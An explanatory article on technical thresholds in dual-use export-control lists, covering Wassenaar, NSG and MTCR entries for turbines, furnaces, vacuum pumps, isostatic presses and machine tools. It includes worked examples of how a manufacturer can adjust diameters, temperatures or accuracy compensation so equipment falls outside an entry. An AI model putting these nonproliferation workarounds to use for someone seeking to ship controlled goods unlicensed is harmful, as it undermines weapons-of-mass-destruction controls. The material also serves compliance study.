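# Technical Thresholds in Export Controls on Dual-Use Manufacturing Equipment, and How Equipment Is Adjusted to Fall Outside Them

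## What is a control threshold, and why do export-control lists use them?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and many dual-use items, which the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* defines as goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Lasers, machine tools, pumps and computer chips are typical. Governments do not want to license every exported laser, so they publish control lists. For most dual-use equipment, a list entry names a type of machine and limits coverage by one or more measurable properties, called control parameters. The value at which coverage begins or ends is a threshold.

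*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), an Oxford doctoral thesis on how control lists come about, reproduces an example from the 2007 list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common controls. The entry covers marine gas turbine engines that both have a continuous power rating of 24,245 kilowatts or more and burn no more than 0.219 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour over the range from 35 to 100 per cent of power. An engine rated at 20,000 kilowatts falls outside the entry and can usually be exported without a licence.

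*Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes how three people have to read such an entry before a machine crosses a border. The exporter works out whether the product matches an entry, a licensing officer checks the description on the application against the list, and a customs officer decides whether the object in the shipment is the one on the licence. A mistake by any of them lets a controlled item through or holds up one that isn't controlled.

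A threshold also helps determine which technical knowledge is controlled. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". Under the general technology note in the 2007 Wassenaar list, this technology stays controlled even when it also applies to equipment outside the list. A firm might therefore be free to export a machine that falls below a threshold but still need a licence for some of its drawings.

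### From international lists to national law

Most entries on national lists began in one of four export-control regimes, which are groups of states that agree on common lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use goods that could serve a nuclear programme. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items.

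None of the four regimes can itself require a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in September 1996, takes decisions by consensus and leaves each member to apply the lists through its own legislation and at its own discretion. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) describes it as voluntary and non-binding. Evans explains that, by general understanding, a state may add items to the common lists but may not remove any. That understanding is not entirely firm, since a footnote in the 2007 list records that France, Russia and Ukraine regarded the dual-use list as a reference for selecting goods. The 42 members named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China.

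On its export-control list, the UK government prints a code letter beneath each classification that came from an international agreement: W for Wassenaar, N for the NSG's dual-use list, M for the MTCR, and A for the Australia Group. The European Union's common list draws on the same agreements. According to the Commerce Department page *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, the US Commerce Control List includes Wassenaar's dual-use items under the heading of national security. Global Affairs Canada tells exporters which edition of each regime's list the Canadian list incorporates.

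National and EU control lists can lag months behind Wassenaar's. Wassenaar's members agreed the 2025 changes in Vienna on 3 and 4 December, updating entries on lasers and imaging sensors, among others, and dropping some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The European Commission announced its matching update on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update could take effect only after the Council and the European Parliament had two months to object. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave advance warning in October. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a website's copy of the later version, records that the regulations went before Parliament on 3 November and were due in force on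 1 December. A threshold agreed in one December may therefore not bind a British exporter until the next, and for some months a machine can need a licence in one member state but not in its neighbour.

Both updates also went beyond the common list by controlling some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. The British notice attributes these controls to wider international commitments. Consensus is hard to reach among 42 states that include both sides of a war, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the regimes still made incremental updates in 2025.

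### From names to numbers

Early lists had no thresholds. The Declaration of London of 1909, which produced the first multilateral lists of goods that a navy might seize in wartime, named fourteen classes of "conditional contraband", including foodstuffs, barbed wire, horseshoes and field glasses. A navy could capture these goods only if they were on their way to the enemy's forces or government, so nearly everything depended on an object's destination and little on its description. This scheme failed during the world wars, when states moved one class of goods after another onto the stricter lists until almost all trade counted as contraband.

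Export controls began using numerical thresholds during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1993, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a group of seventeen Western-aligned states, met in Paris to agree on what its members would withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom never published its lists, but its members published nearly identical national versions, and Evans reconstructs the history from the British ones.

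In 1954 the British list of goods under full embargo filled six two-column pages. Most entries gave a name and perhaps one or two characteristics. The whole entry for computers was "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines", so anyone who could recognise a computer could apply it.

From 1958 the drafters increasingly described parameters and gave a value for each. By 1976 the computer entry, by then item 1565, ran to three two-column pages. The neighbouring entry for electronic components grew from seven lines when it first appeared in 1960 to a page and a half in 1976, with exceptions nested inside exceptions. By 1972 it already covered, among other things, assemblies with more than 75 parts per cubic inch. In March 1990 the combined groups for electronics and computing came to 56 pages, while the group for chemical and petroleum equipment had shrunk to less than one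 page.

For much of the period, this growth accompanied a narrowing of the embargo. Year after year, the preface to the British list stated that the net effect of the changes was to reduce the embargo's scope. Evans draws the explanation from the political scientist Mastanduno. The United States, at least in CoCom's first decade and again in the early 1980s, wanted to deny the Soviet Union anything that would strengthen its economy. The European members, who had more trade to lose, wanted to withhold only goods that made a direct and significant contribution to military power. A short entry is enough for the American aim, but the European one requires a much longer entry because the drafter has to keep dangerous computers on the list while releasing ordinary ones. A performance figure is a convenient way to do that, so on this history thresholds serve largely to release goods from control.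 American delegates also regularly vetoed the removal of items, which may partly explain why entries acquired qualifications instead of disappearing.

By the end of the 1980s the list was lopsided and out of date, and with the Cold War ending, several European members doubted that it was worth keeping in that form. In June 1990 CoCom began the Core List revision. Members started with an empty list, and whoever wanted an item on it had to justify it, whereas previously the burden had fallen on those who wanted it off. They also replaced the old groups with nine categories, from advanced materials to aerospace, each with separate sections for equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology. Wassenaar took over this structure when it replaced CoCom, and the British dual-use list still follows it, with a nuclear category in front. By the time of the revision, measured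 parameters were the normal way to write a dual-use control, and members did not bring back the one-line entry.

### What each kind of wording asks of a customs officer

Suppose a customs officer has to decide whether a marine gas turbine may leave the country. How hard the decision is depends on how the export-control list is worded.

A list that named particular companies' products would be the quickest to apply, because the officer would only have to read the nameplate. But it would be nearly worthless since, as Evans points out, a company could take its product off the list by renaming it, and keeping the list current would take extreme effort. A list that named general types, as the 1954 list named computers, would be harder to evade and almost as easy to apply, but the licensing office would receive an application for every ferry engine.

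Lists of military goods mostly rely on design intent. The British military list, for instance, covers smooth-bore weapons "specially designed for military use". A customs officer inspecting a shipment cannot see what the designer intended. The evidence is in drawings, contracts and development records at the manufacturer's offices, and even those may be ambiguous. Under Wassenaar's first drafting guidelines, from 1996, a "specially designed" object has particular features for a particular purpose, and its design will typically have taken extensive research and development. Plain "designed for" meant a more general design that typically needed no such effort. These definitions help lawyers more than customs officers. The difficulty of establishing intent matters a great deal for a turbine that could drive either a ferry or a frigate, but seldom for howitzers, because few have had civilian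 uses.

End use is the most direct test of what governments care about, but it is the hardest to apply at a port. The officer would have to know what the buyer will do with the engine after delivery, and has only the buyer's word as evidence. Evans describes use as notoriously difficult to establish, which is why British practice on contraband had turned to the destination of the goods well before the 1860s. States still consider end use, but mostly through separate catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects that it will be used for a prohibited purpose.

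With a threshold, the officer compares a rating with a figure in the list, and someone competent can check the result. The engine either reaches 24,245 kilowatts or it does not, whoever designed it and whoever is buying it. The officer cannot see an engine's power by looking at it, and so depends on a data sheet, which the exporter usually supplies, or on a test by an agreed method. Some entries take considerable expertise to apply. The European list, for example, has no entry for "infrared cameras" as such. One entry that covers some of them specifies an array of detectors made from a particular kind of heat-sensitive material, with a response at wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. The NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group have all written handbooks to help officials match objects to entries, though in 2014 only the MTCR's was public.

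### Why the drafting guidelines avoid subjective wording

The negotiators who set up Wassenaar wrote guidelines for list drafters in 1996 but never formally adopted them. The members revised and adopted the guidelines in 2007 and 2008. Under the revised text, which Evans quotes at length, entries on the military list need less specificity than those on the dual-use list. Dual-use entries should have "clear and objective specifications", built from parameters that industry already knows and their thresholds. Drafters should avoid subjective controls, which the guidelines define as controls that treat an item differently depending on its use.

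One reason for using thresholds is to make entries clear enough for licensing and enforcement officials in all the participating countries to apply uniformly, which was an aim of the 1996 text. Wassenaar has no court or inspectors, and each member interprets the list for itself. If an entry depended on a machine's purpose, forty-odd governments could look at the same machine and reach different findings in good faith, and exporters in strict countries would lose sales to those in lenient ones. A threshold in kilowatts leaves less room for differing interpretations.

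A numerical threshold also keeps its meaning across languages, although the words around it can still need correction. When Wassenaar's English text on unmanned aerial vehicles was translated into Russian, the wording turned out to cover model aircraft, and the members had to add a note excluding them. An older entry on parachutes used "rangers", an American term, and "paratroopers", a British one, until the drafters settled on "parachutists" in 2009.

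The rule is advice and has exceptions. As an example of what drafters should avoid, the guidelines cite a note in the list then in force, which released certain integrated circuits from one of the microprocessor entries if they were for civil cars or railway trains. The same chip was therefore controlled or not depending on the buyer's line of business. The note was there because somebody had wanted to spare the car industry. One of the officials who led the revision told Evans that it was hard to find a part of the list that followed the rules perfectly.

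In place of purpose, the guidelines offer logic. An entry opens with a heading sentence that names the equipment, followed by conditions joined with "and" or "or". An entry for continuous lasers in 2007 shows how this works. For a laser with a wavelength between 975 and 1,150 nanometres and a single-mode beam, the entry applied if

(efficiency > 12% and output power > 100 W) or output power > 150 W.

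The entry covered a 120-watt laser at 15 per cent efficiency but not at 10 per cent. Above 150 watts, efficiency made no difference. Two people with the same measurements should reach the same result.

Evans lists several drawbacks to this kind of precision. A specific list needs constant updating and has to be complicated to cover everything of concern, and a sufficiently exact description of a sensitive item may come close to publishing a blueprint. A broad list avoids these problems but leads to more licence applications and more argument over what the words mean. Officials have to be paid either way, to keep a specific list current or to interpret a broad one. A more detailed list also gives a company more room to argue that its product is not on it, which directly affects the control of equipment near a limit.

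### Does a parameter list describe a technology?

Thresholds are usually defended as objective. Evans objects that a list of parameters constructs a category rather than describing a technology that already existed, and calls what the drafters do "inscribing".

Evans begins by asking how many technologies the 1976 entry for electronic components controls. Its title names four. One of them, microcircuits, divides into four kinds, and the entry covers these kinds except for circuits that meet a series of listed conditions, some of which have their own exceptions. Evans compares this to asking how many widgets are in a box and being told that none of them is blue. The technologies cannot be counted because the entry defines what it controls by a product's characteristics rather than as a set of objects.

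Another example is a Wassenaar member state's 2007 proposal to control new, compact fibre lasers. The proposal was titled "Fibre Lasers", but that term appeared nowhere on the list and the amendment did not add it. The amendment defined the controlled lasers by bandwidth, efficiency and power, so it would have covered any type of laser with the specified values and excluded fibre lasers without them.

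Evans also argues that the characteristics are negotiated between officials who see dual-use technology as a problem of control and officials who see it as a matter of markets. They look for a parameter and a value that both groups can accept, and they can sign the result without agreeing on what the technology is or why it matters. The 2014 report makes the claim political by arguing that calling a list "objective" suggests that certain goods are dangerous by their very nature, which takes the choice out of debate.

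Power and wavelength are physical quantities, so a Russian and an American instrument will give the same reading, which is enough for the guidelines' purposes. Evans instead disputes the claim that the threshold marks the point where the danger begins. A turbine works no differently at 24,245 kilowatts than at 24,244. People chose to measure power and set the number with both military and commercial considerations in mind. The thesis supports this well with evidence from four decades of British lists and about seventy interviews, meetings and exchanges, mostly with officials. Its larger theory of rival "framings" is an interpretation of that record, and one can accept the history without accepting the theory.

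A control-list entry is a set of values, so a manufacturer can take a machine outside it by changing one of them, and the machine may otherwise remain much the same. If the entry described a technology instead, the manufacturer would have to make something else to fall outside it.

### Avoidance and evasion

A manufacturer can lawfully avoid an entry by changing the equipment, but misstating the equipment's performance is unlawful evasion. In the turbine example, a manufacturer might have a design for 25,000 kilowatts and a foreign customer who does not want to wait for a licence. If the manufacturer redesigns the engine to deliver 24,000 kilowatts on the standard rating, the engine is outside the entry, even though the firm chose that figure to escape it. A catch-all control may still apply if the firm knows or suspects a prohibited use. Shipping the 25,000-kilowatt engine with a data sheet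 that gives 24,000 would be evasion.

The paperwork in the two cases could be identical. The number is true in just one of them, and a customs officer who has only the data sheet cannot tell which. A third engine is harder to classify. It has the full 25,000-kilowatt design, but a limiter holds it to 24,000. The manufacturer has hidden nothing, and the engine delivers the output stated on the data sheet. Whether the entry covers it depends on the wording, particularly whether the threshold applies to the machine's rating as sold or to the output it is capable of.

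## How does a list entry for a furnace, press or vacuum pump work?

The entry for induction furnaces in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) has most of the parts found in other entries. An induction furnace melts metal with a coil that carries alternating current. The entry covers furnaces that work in a vacuum or an inert gas, which keeps air away from the hot metal, if they can operate above 850 °C, have an induction coil 600 mm or less in diameter, and are designed for a power input of 5 kilowatts or more. These furnaces are listed because they can cast the metals used in nuclear weapons as well as ordinary alloys.

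The entry is numbered 2B226 on the British and European lists. The 2 stands for materials processing and the B for test and production equipment. The next digit usually shows which regime the control came from. In this category, the UK government marks most entries in the 000s as Wassenaar controls, most of those in the 100s as missile controls, most of those in the 200s as nuclear controls and most of those in the 300s as Australia Group controls.

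A machine is outside the entry if it is not of the type named in the heading, whatever its performance. Below the conditions, an entry may have notes that widen or narrow its coverage, technical notes that define a term or a test, and pointers to related entries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), the US list, double quotation marks indicate a term defined elsewhere in the regulations, and single quotation marks indicate a term whose definition applies to one entry. A term without quotation marks may still have a special definition, because the Bureau leaves the marks off some common terms to keep the text readable.

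The furnace and press values in the NSG's July 2023 text match those in the British list of December 2025, and the changes in between concerned other equipment. In March 2025 the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025), a British notice of coming amendments, listed six entries affected by NSG decisions, none for a furnace, press or pump. The European list of November 2025 follows the NSG's July 2024 text, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). In slides for a May 2026 conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) named only one dual-use change from its 2025 meeting. It affected the entry for turboexpanders, which cool a gas by expanding it.

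Two NSG members can have different numbers in force because, according to those slides, each government decides whether to act on changes when the group announces them or wait until the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes them. The group posts agreed changes on its website after each annual meeting and sends the accumulated changes to the agency every three years. The agency published the latest set on 21 April 2026.

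### Why each "and" adds a way out

As a logical test, the furnace entry looks like this:

controlled-atmosphere induction furnace AND temperature above 850 °C AND coil diameter of 600 mm or less AND power of 5 kW or more.

A hypothetical furnace that reaches 1,400 °C and has a 500 mm coil and a 60 kW supply meets every condition, so the entry covers it. With a 620 mm coil, it would fall outside the entry even at the same temperature and power. A furnace that could reach only 800 °C, or one designed for 4 kW, would also fall outside.

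When an entry joins its conditions with "and", a machine that fails any one of them falls outside the entry. Three conditions can be met or not met in eight combinations, and the entry covers only one of them. With a fourth condition, it would cover one in sixteen. If the three conditions were joined with "or" instead, the entry would cover seven of the eight combinations, and a manufacturer would have to make sure the machine met none of the conditions to keep it outside the entry. These counts do not show how many real furnaces fall into each group, since some combinations are common and others hardly exist.

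Drafters accept that each added condition gives equipment another way to fall outside the entry, because they want to leave ordinary equipment uncontrolled. The power condition excludes a jeweller's 3 kW furnace, and the coil condition excludes a foundry's largest furnaces. A manufacturer whose furnace falls just inside the entry can also adjust it to fail one of these conditions.

A furnace designed for exactly 5 kW meets the power condition, because the entry says "5 kW or more", but one whose maximum is exactly the listed temperature does not meet the temperature condition, because the entry says "above". The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists that temperature as 1,123 kelvin, with 850 °C in brackets, and treats the value in international units as the official one. Since 1,123 kelvin is 849.85 °C, a furnace with a true maximum of 849.9 °C would meet the condition. Few furnace thermometers could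 settle a case that close, but an official should use the kelvin figure.

### Three conditions for a vacuum pump

The vacuum pump entry, 2B231 on the British list, also covers only equipment that meets all three of its conditions: an input throat of 380 mm or more, a pumping speed of 15 cubic metres per second or more, and an ultimate vacuum better than 13 millipascals. The ultimate vacuum is the lowest pressure a pump can reach, so "better" means lower. The NSG lists these pumps because they can be used in plants that separate uranium isotopes.

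Two technical notes fix the test conditions, because laboratories using different methods could otherwise put the same pump on opposite sides of the threshold. The tester measures pumping speed with nitrogen or air, since a pump moves different gases at different speeds. The tester measures ultimate vacuum at the pump's input with the input blocked off, so that leaks in a customer's vacuum chamber don't affect the result.

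The throat condition probably releases very little. At the low pressures where these pumps work, gas molecules drift into the opening at a rate that depends on its area. For nitrogen at room temperature, the most that can enter is about 118 cubic metres per second for each square metre of opening. A round throat 380 mm across has an area of 0.113 square metres, so it can admit at most

118 × 0.113 ≈ 13.3 cubic metres per second.

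That is below the 15 required by the speed condition. To reach 15, a pump needs a throat of roughly 400 mm, which already satisfies the throat condition. An added condition therefore creates a new way to fall outside the entry only if some machine can fail it while meeting all the others. The throat condition may still help a customs officer, who can check it with a tape measure.

A pump outside 2B231 may still fall under another entry. Entry 2B233 covers certain scroll pumps, which move gas with a pair of spiral-shaped parts. Their flow only has to reach 50 cubic metres per hour, but every surface that touches the process gas must be made of a listed material, such as stainless steel or aluminium. Entry 2B350.i, which comes from the Australia Group, covers vacuum pumps with a specified maximum flow above 5 cubic metres per hour if all the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of listed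 corrosion-resistant materials. The threshold in 2B231, a nuclear entry, is 15 cubic metres per second, or 54,000 cubic metres per hour, which is more than ten thousand times as high. The gap is so large because 2B350.i is meant to cover pumps that can withstand corrosive substances, and small pumps can do that too.

Under a note to 2B350, the materials of gaskets, seals, screws and similar sealing parts don't count towards a condition on "all surfaces" if the parts are designed to be interchangeable. Otherwise, a single rubber gasket could take equipment outside the entry.

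### Upper limits and ranges

Some entries control equipment below a limit rather than above it. The limit on the furnace's coil diameter is one example, since larger furnaces fall outside the entry. Others set both a lower and an upper limit. The NSG's entry for arc furnaces, which melt metal with an electric arc, covers those with consumable electrode capacities "between 1000 and 20000 cm3" that can also melt metal above 1,700 °C. On the British list, chemical reaction vessels made of certain materials need a licence if their volume is greater than 0.1 and less than 20 cubic metres.

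A range combines two conditions, and equipment that fails either one falls outside it. The entry for arc furnaces covers electrode capacities between 1,000 and 20,000 cubic centimetres, so it excludes a furnace with a capacity of 25,000 as well as one of 900. The upper limit presumably exempts large equipment for bulk industrial production. The word "between" leaves unclear whether a capacity of exactly 1,000 or 20,000 cubic centimetres is covered. The entry for reaction vessels avoids this problem by using "greater than" and "less than".

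Entry 2B119 covers certain precision machines for balancing rotating parts, but only if they cannot balance a part heavier than 3 kg. A machine that can balance heavier parts is outside the entry, and the exporter has to check 2B219, which sets different conditions for machines that balance parts weighing between 0.9 and 23 kg.

### "Capable of", "designed for" and "operating at"

To meet the furnace entry's temperature and power criteria, a furnace must be "capable of" operating above 850 °C but "designed for" an input of 5 kW or more. If its coil and lining would withstand 1,400 °C but its controller stops the heating at 800 °C, it is unclear whether the furnace is "capable of" operating above 850 °C. The marine turbine with a limiter raises the same question.

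If the entry covered furnaces "operating at" more than 850 °C, the manufacturer could argue that this one never does. "Capable of" is broader because it ordinarily includes what a machine could do as well as what it does now, which favours covering the furnace. "Designed for" puts the focus on the engineering documents. If the drawings and the power supply were for 60 kW, a low setting on the control panel would not change the design.

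The NSG's list does not define "capable of" in its general definitions. The closest guidance is in the entries for strong metals. One entry covers certain aluminium alloys "capable of" a tensile strength (the pulling stress a metal can bear before breaking) of 460 megapascals. Under a technical note, this includes alloys "before or after heat treatment", so a soft bar meets the condition if heat treatment would make it strong enough. If the same reasoning applied to machines, a furnace entry would still cover a furnace whose limiter the buyer could easily remove.

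That argument is good but incomplete. Heat treatment is a routine step in using an alloy, whereas raising a furnace's temperature might take anything from a changed setting to a new lining and power supply. Almost any furnace is "capable of" higher temperatures if the buyer may rebuild it, so the phrase needs a limit. The NSG leaves that limit to national authorities, and does so explicitly in its entry for frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors. The entry uses "operating at", and in a note the NSG tells governments to decide whether a particular device meets the values by "taking into account hardware and software constraints".

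Drafters can also specify in an entry how equipment should be assessed. Entry 2B122 covers certain centrifuges designed to take slip rings, which carry electrical signals to a rotating part. A note keeps these centrifuges under control whether or not the rings are fitted at the time of export, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the entry by leaving them off. The chemical pump entry instead uses the "manufacturer's specified maximum flow-rate", so an exporter checks the pump's published rating.

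The wording is not always so deliberate. The NSG controls plasma torches, which heat metal in some melting furnaces, if they are both "operating at" a power greater than 50 kW and, in the next line, "capable of operating" above 1,200 °C. Nothing in the entry explains the difference. A lawyer might read the two phrases differently, while an engineer might take both to mean the torch's rating.

### Exclusions and notes that apply to every entry

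A note below the furnace conditions excludes furnaces designed for processing semiconductor wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips. Such a furnace falls outside the entry even if it far exceeds the temperature and power limits.

This exclusion depends on the designer's purpose, so it is as hard to check at a port as the design-intent wording on military lists. But it means chipmakers do not need a nuclear-related licence for ordinary production equipment.

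Some wafer furnaces that fall under the exclusion are still controlled by another entry. The British version of the entry refers the reader to 3B001, which covers some semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and a furnace that meets 3B001 needs a licence under it. Similarly, the phrase "other than those specified in 9B001 and 3B001" in the furnace entry's heading means that furnaces specified in those entries are controlled there instead. If a product is subject to US export rules but meets no entry on the list, the exporter classifies it as EAR99 and can often ship it without a licence.

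A furnace's status under the entry also affects the status of its power supply. Paragraph b covers power supplies with an output of 5 kW or more if they are specially designed for furnaces in paragraph a. If a wider coil takes a furnace outside paragraph a, paragraph b no longer covers its specially designed power supply. The NSG's press entry treats dies, moulds and controls in the same way, so changing one value can take a whole set of equipment outside an entry.

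General notes at the front of the NSG's list limit some of these ways of avoiding control. The list covers second-hand equipment as well as new. Another note says that exporting a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product should not defeat the control if the component is the product's principal element and could feasibly be removed or used for other purposes. Governments are to weigh the quantity, value and technical know-how involved. A listed pump bolted to a simple frame would probably still need a licence, but the same pump inside a large coating plant is harder to judge. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) has general notes on both points.

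### Three entries for one kind of press

An isostatic press squeezes an object equally from all sides, usually with gas or liquid in a closed chamber. Manufacturers use these presses to bond metals, compact metal powder and close hidden defects in castings. The missile list includes them because they can also make nose tips for re-entry vehicles and inserts for rocket nozzles, according to *Pyrolytic Technology*, a chapter of an older US handbook on missile controls. The NSG lists them for their possible use in nuclear weapons programmes, and Wassenaar has its own entry for the larger hot presses.

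| Entry | Regime | Maximum working pressure | Temperature | Inside diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B204 | NSG | 69 MPa or more | No condition | More than 152 mm |
| 2B104 | MTCR | 69 MPa or more | Designed for 600 °C or more | 254 mm or more |
| 2B004 | Wassenaar | More than 207 MPa, or meets another alternative | More than 1,500 °C, or meets another alternative | 406 mm or more |

MPa stands for megapascals, and 69 MPa is about 680 times atmospheric pressure. The first two entries join all their conditions with "and". The Wassenaar entry mixes the two connectives:

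hot isostatic press AND diameter of 406 mm or more AND (pressure above 207 MPa OR temperature above 1,500 °C OR equipment for hydrocarbon impregnation).

A hot press falls outside the Wassenaar entry if its chamber is narrower than the entry specifies or it has none of the three features in brackets. Lowering the pressure of a press that also reaches 1,600 °C does not take it outside the entry, because the temperature alone meets the bracketed condition.

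Several of these figures look odd because they appear to be conversions from US units. *Pyrolytic Technology* gives 69 MPa beside 10,000 pounds per square inch and 254 mm beside 10 inches. In those units, 207 MPa is about 30,000 pounds per square inch, and the other two diameters are about 6 and 16 inches.

A large press could meet all three entries, so the British list puts them in order. Entry 2B104 covers presses "other than those specified in 2B004", and 2B204 covers presses in neither of the other two entries. An exporter starts with 2B004 and stops at the first entry that fits. The regimes' own lists have no such order, and a press under 2B104 will also meet the NSG's conditions. The British list shows this overlap by printing both a missile code and a nuclear code beside 2B104.

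A hypothetical press has a maximum working pressure of 150 MPa and a maximum temperature of 1,600 °C. Its steel pressure vessel has an inside diameter of 450 mm. The insulated furnace chamber inside the vessel has an inside diameter of 300 mm, and a removable basket in the chamber leaves 240 mm for the workpiece. The exporter could therefore give the press's inside diameter as 450, 300 or 240 mm.

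Under a technical note to 2B004 and 2B204, the diameter is measured in the chamber where the press reaches both its working temperature and its working pressure, without fixtures. When the furnace chamber sits inside the pressure chamber, as here, the relevant figure is the furnace's inside diameter, 300 mm. The space between the furnace and the steel wall is excluded because it is under pressure but not at working temperature, and the basket is disregarded because it is a fixture.

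The press meets the temperature alternative in 2B004, but the entry does not cover it because its 300 mm diameter is below the 406 mm minimum. An exporter who used the steel vessel's 450 mm diameter instead would have wrongly placed the press in this entry.

The press meets all three conditions of 2B104: 150 MPa is more than 69 MPa, 1,600 °C is more than 600 °C, and 300 mm is more than 254 mm. The British list does not print the diameter note under this entry, but this makes no difference here because the furnace chamber and the steel vessel both exceed 254 mm. Only measuring the basket would give the opposite answer. The press therefore belongs in 2B104, and the exporter does not need to consider 2B204. Its pressure and diameter would also satisfy 2B204, but that entry excludes any press that 2B104 covers.

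Now suppose the manufacturer narrows the furnace chamber to 250 mm. If 2B104 follows the same diameter rule, the press is no longer in that entry, but it moves into 2B204, which needs only 152 mm. Limiting the design temperature to 500 °C would have the same result, because the NSG entry has no temperature condition and covers cold presses too. Combining the three entries and removing the overlaps leaves two ways for an isostatic press to be on the list:

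(pressure of 69 MPa or more AND diameter above 152 mm)

OR (hot press AND diameter of 406 mm or more AND (temperature above 1,500 °C OR equipment for hydrocarbon impregnation)).

The formula omits the missile entry because every press that meets it also meets the nuclear one. It omits Wassenaar's 207 MPa threshold for the same reason, and the Wassenaar entry adds only large hot presses that work below 69 MPa. The separate entries still matter for licensing, since governments may treat missile, nuclear and conventional military risks differently for a given destination. A manufacturer who adjusts a press to fall outside one entry has to check the other two to know whether it is off the list.

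## How is a machine tool's accuracy measured for export control?

Measuring a machine tool's accuracy requires a long test, whereas almost anyone can measure a press's diameter once the control entry specifies where to measure it. The accuracy limits are a few micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre, while a human hair is roughly 70 µm thick. The same machine can fall on either side of a limit depending on how the tester handles the machine's corrections and which edition of the test standard applies.

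### Axes and contouring

Machine tools cut metal and other hard materials to shape. A turning machine, or lathe, spins the workpiece against a tool. A milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the workpiece, and a grinding machine uses an abrasive wheel. Under numerical control, a computer moves the machine's parts according to a program. Each controlled direction of movement is an axis. Linear axes are straight slides, usually labelled x, y and z, while rotary axes turn or tilt the tool or the workpiece.

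A simple machine can move to a point, stop and drill a hole. In contouring, the controller drives two or more axes together and continually adjusts their speeds so the tool follows a curve. A five-axis machine typically has three linear and two rotary axes and can coordinate all five while it cuts, so the cutter can follow a twisted surface such as a turbine blade.

*Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a US Commerce Department study, reports that buyers want five-axis machines mainly for their efficiency. One machine can finish a part that would otherwise have to be repositioned between cuts, and each repositioning can introduce error. The civilian uses named in licence applications included making moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. Military uses include making aircraft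 structures, gyroscope parts and quiet submarine propellers, which were at issue in the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale to the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

### What the nuclear entry covers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists machine tools that can be fitted, "according to the manufacturer's technical specifications", with electronics for contouring in two or more axes. Shipping a machine without its controller therefore does not remove it from this category. Further conditions depend on the type of machine.

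| Machine | Accuracy condition | Alternative conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | Better than 6 µm, if it can machine diameters above 35 mm | None |
| Milling | Better than 6 µm | Two or more contouring rotary axes, or five or more axes coordinated at once |
| Grinding | Better than 4 µm | Same as for milling |
| Electrical discharge, except wire type | None | Two or more rotary axes coordinated for contouring |

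"Better" accuracy means a lower figure. The accuracy condition applies to "any linear axis", so a machine meets it if its best axis does. The entry therefore covers a milling machine whose three slides test at 9, 8 and 5.5 µm, because of the 5.5 µm slide. It also covers a five-axis milling machine that tests at 20 µm, because having five axes is enough by itself.

One note exempts milling machines with more than 2 m of travel on the x-axis if the accuracy of that axis is worse than 30 µm. Another exempts machines that can make only gears, crankshafts or camshafts, cutting tools, or extruder screws. A lathe that can also mill must meet the conditions for both turning and milling to stay outside the entry. It may still fall under a separate entry for precision measuring equipment if it can also work as a measuring machine.

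Some British controls apply to much less accurate machines. A schedule headed *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology* covers numerically controlled machine tools outside the main entries if any linear axis has a tested accuracy of 30 µm or better.

### How the test produces a number

The nuclear entry uses the 1988 edition of ISO 230-2, a test standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The controller sends a slide to a series of target positions, several times and from both directions, while an instrument records how far from each target the slide stops. For each position and direction, the tester calculates the average deviation, *x̄*, and the standard deviation, *s*, which measures how much the stops scatter. ISO (1988) defines the accuracy of the axis, *A*, as

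*A* = largest value of (*x̄* + 3*s*) − smallest value of (*x̄* − 3*s*),

taken over all the positions and both directions.

The result combines an error that recurs on every pass, perhaps because a drive screw is slightly too long, with random scatter. Suppose a milling machine's slide has average deviations ranging from −0.5 µm at one end to +3 µm at the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 µm everywhere. Its accuracy is

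(3 + 1.5) − (−0.5 − 1.5) = 6.5 µm,

which is outside the 6 µm condition. The manufacturer then maps the recurring error and stores corrections for it in the controller, which reduces the average deviations to between −0.25 and +0.25 µm. The accuracy becomes 3.5 µm. The slide, screw and motor are the same as before, but the machine now meets the condition.

To deal with this, the entry sets its accuracy limit "with all compensations available". The NSG does not define the phrase, but the EU list, in a copy on the parliamentary document exchange IPEX, defines it as after the manufacturer has taken all feasible measures to minimise systematic errors in that model. The NSG's test conditions, however, call for testing the machine with any compensation that is "to be exported with the machine". If the manufacturer sells the correction as an option and the customer declines it, the EU definition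 points to 3.5 µm and the NSG's test condition to 6.5 µm.

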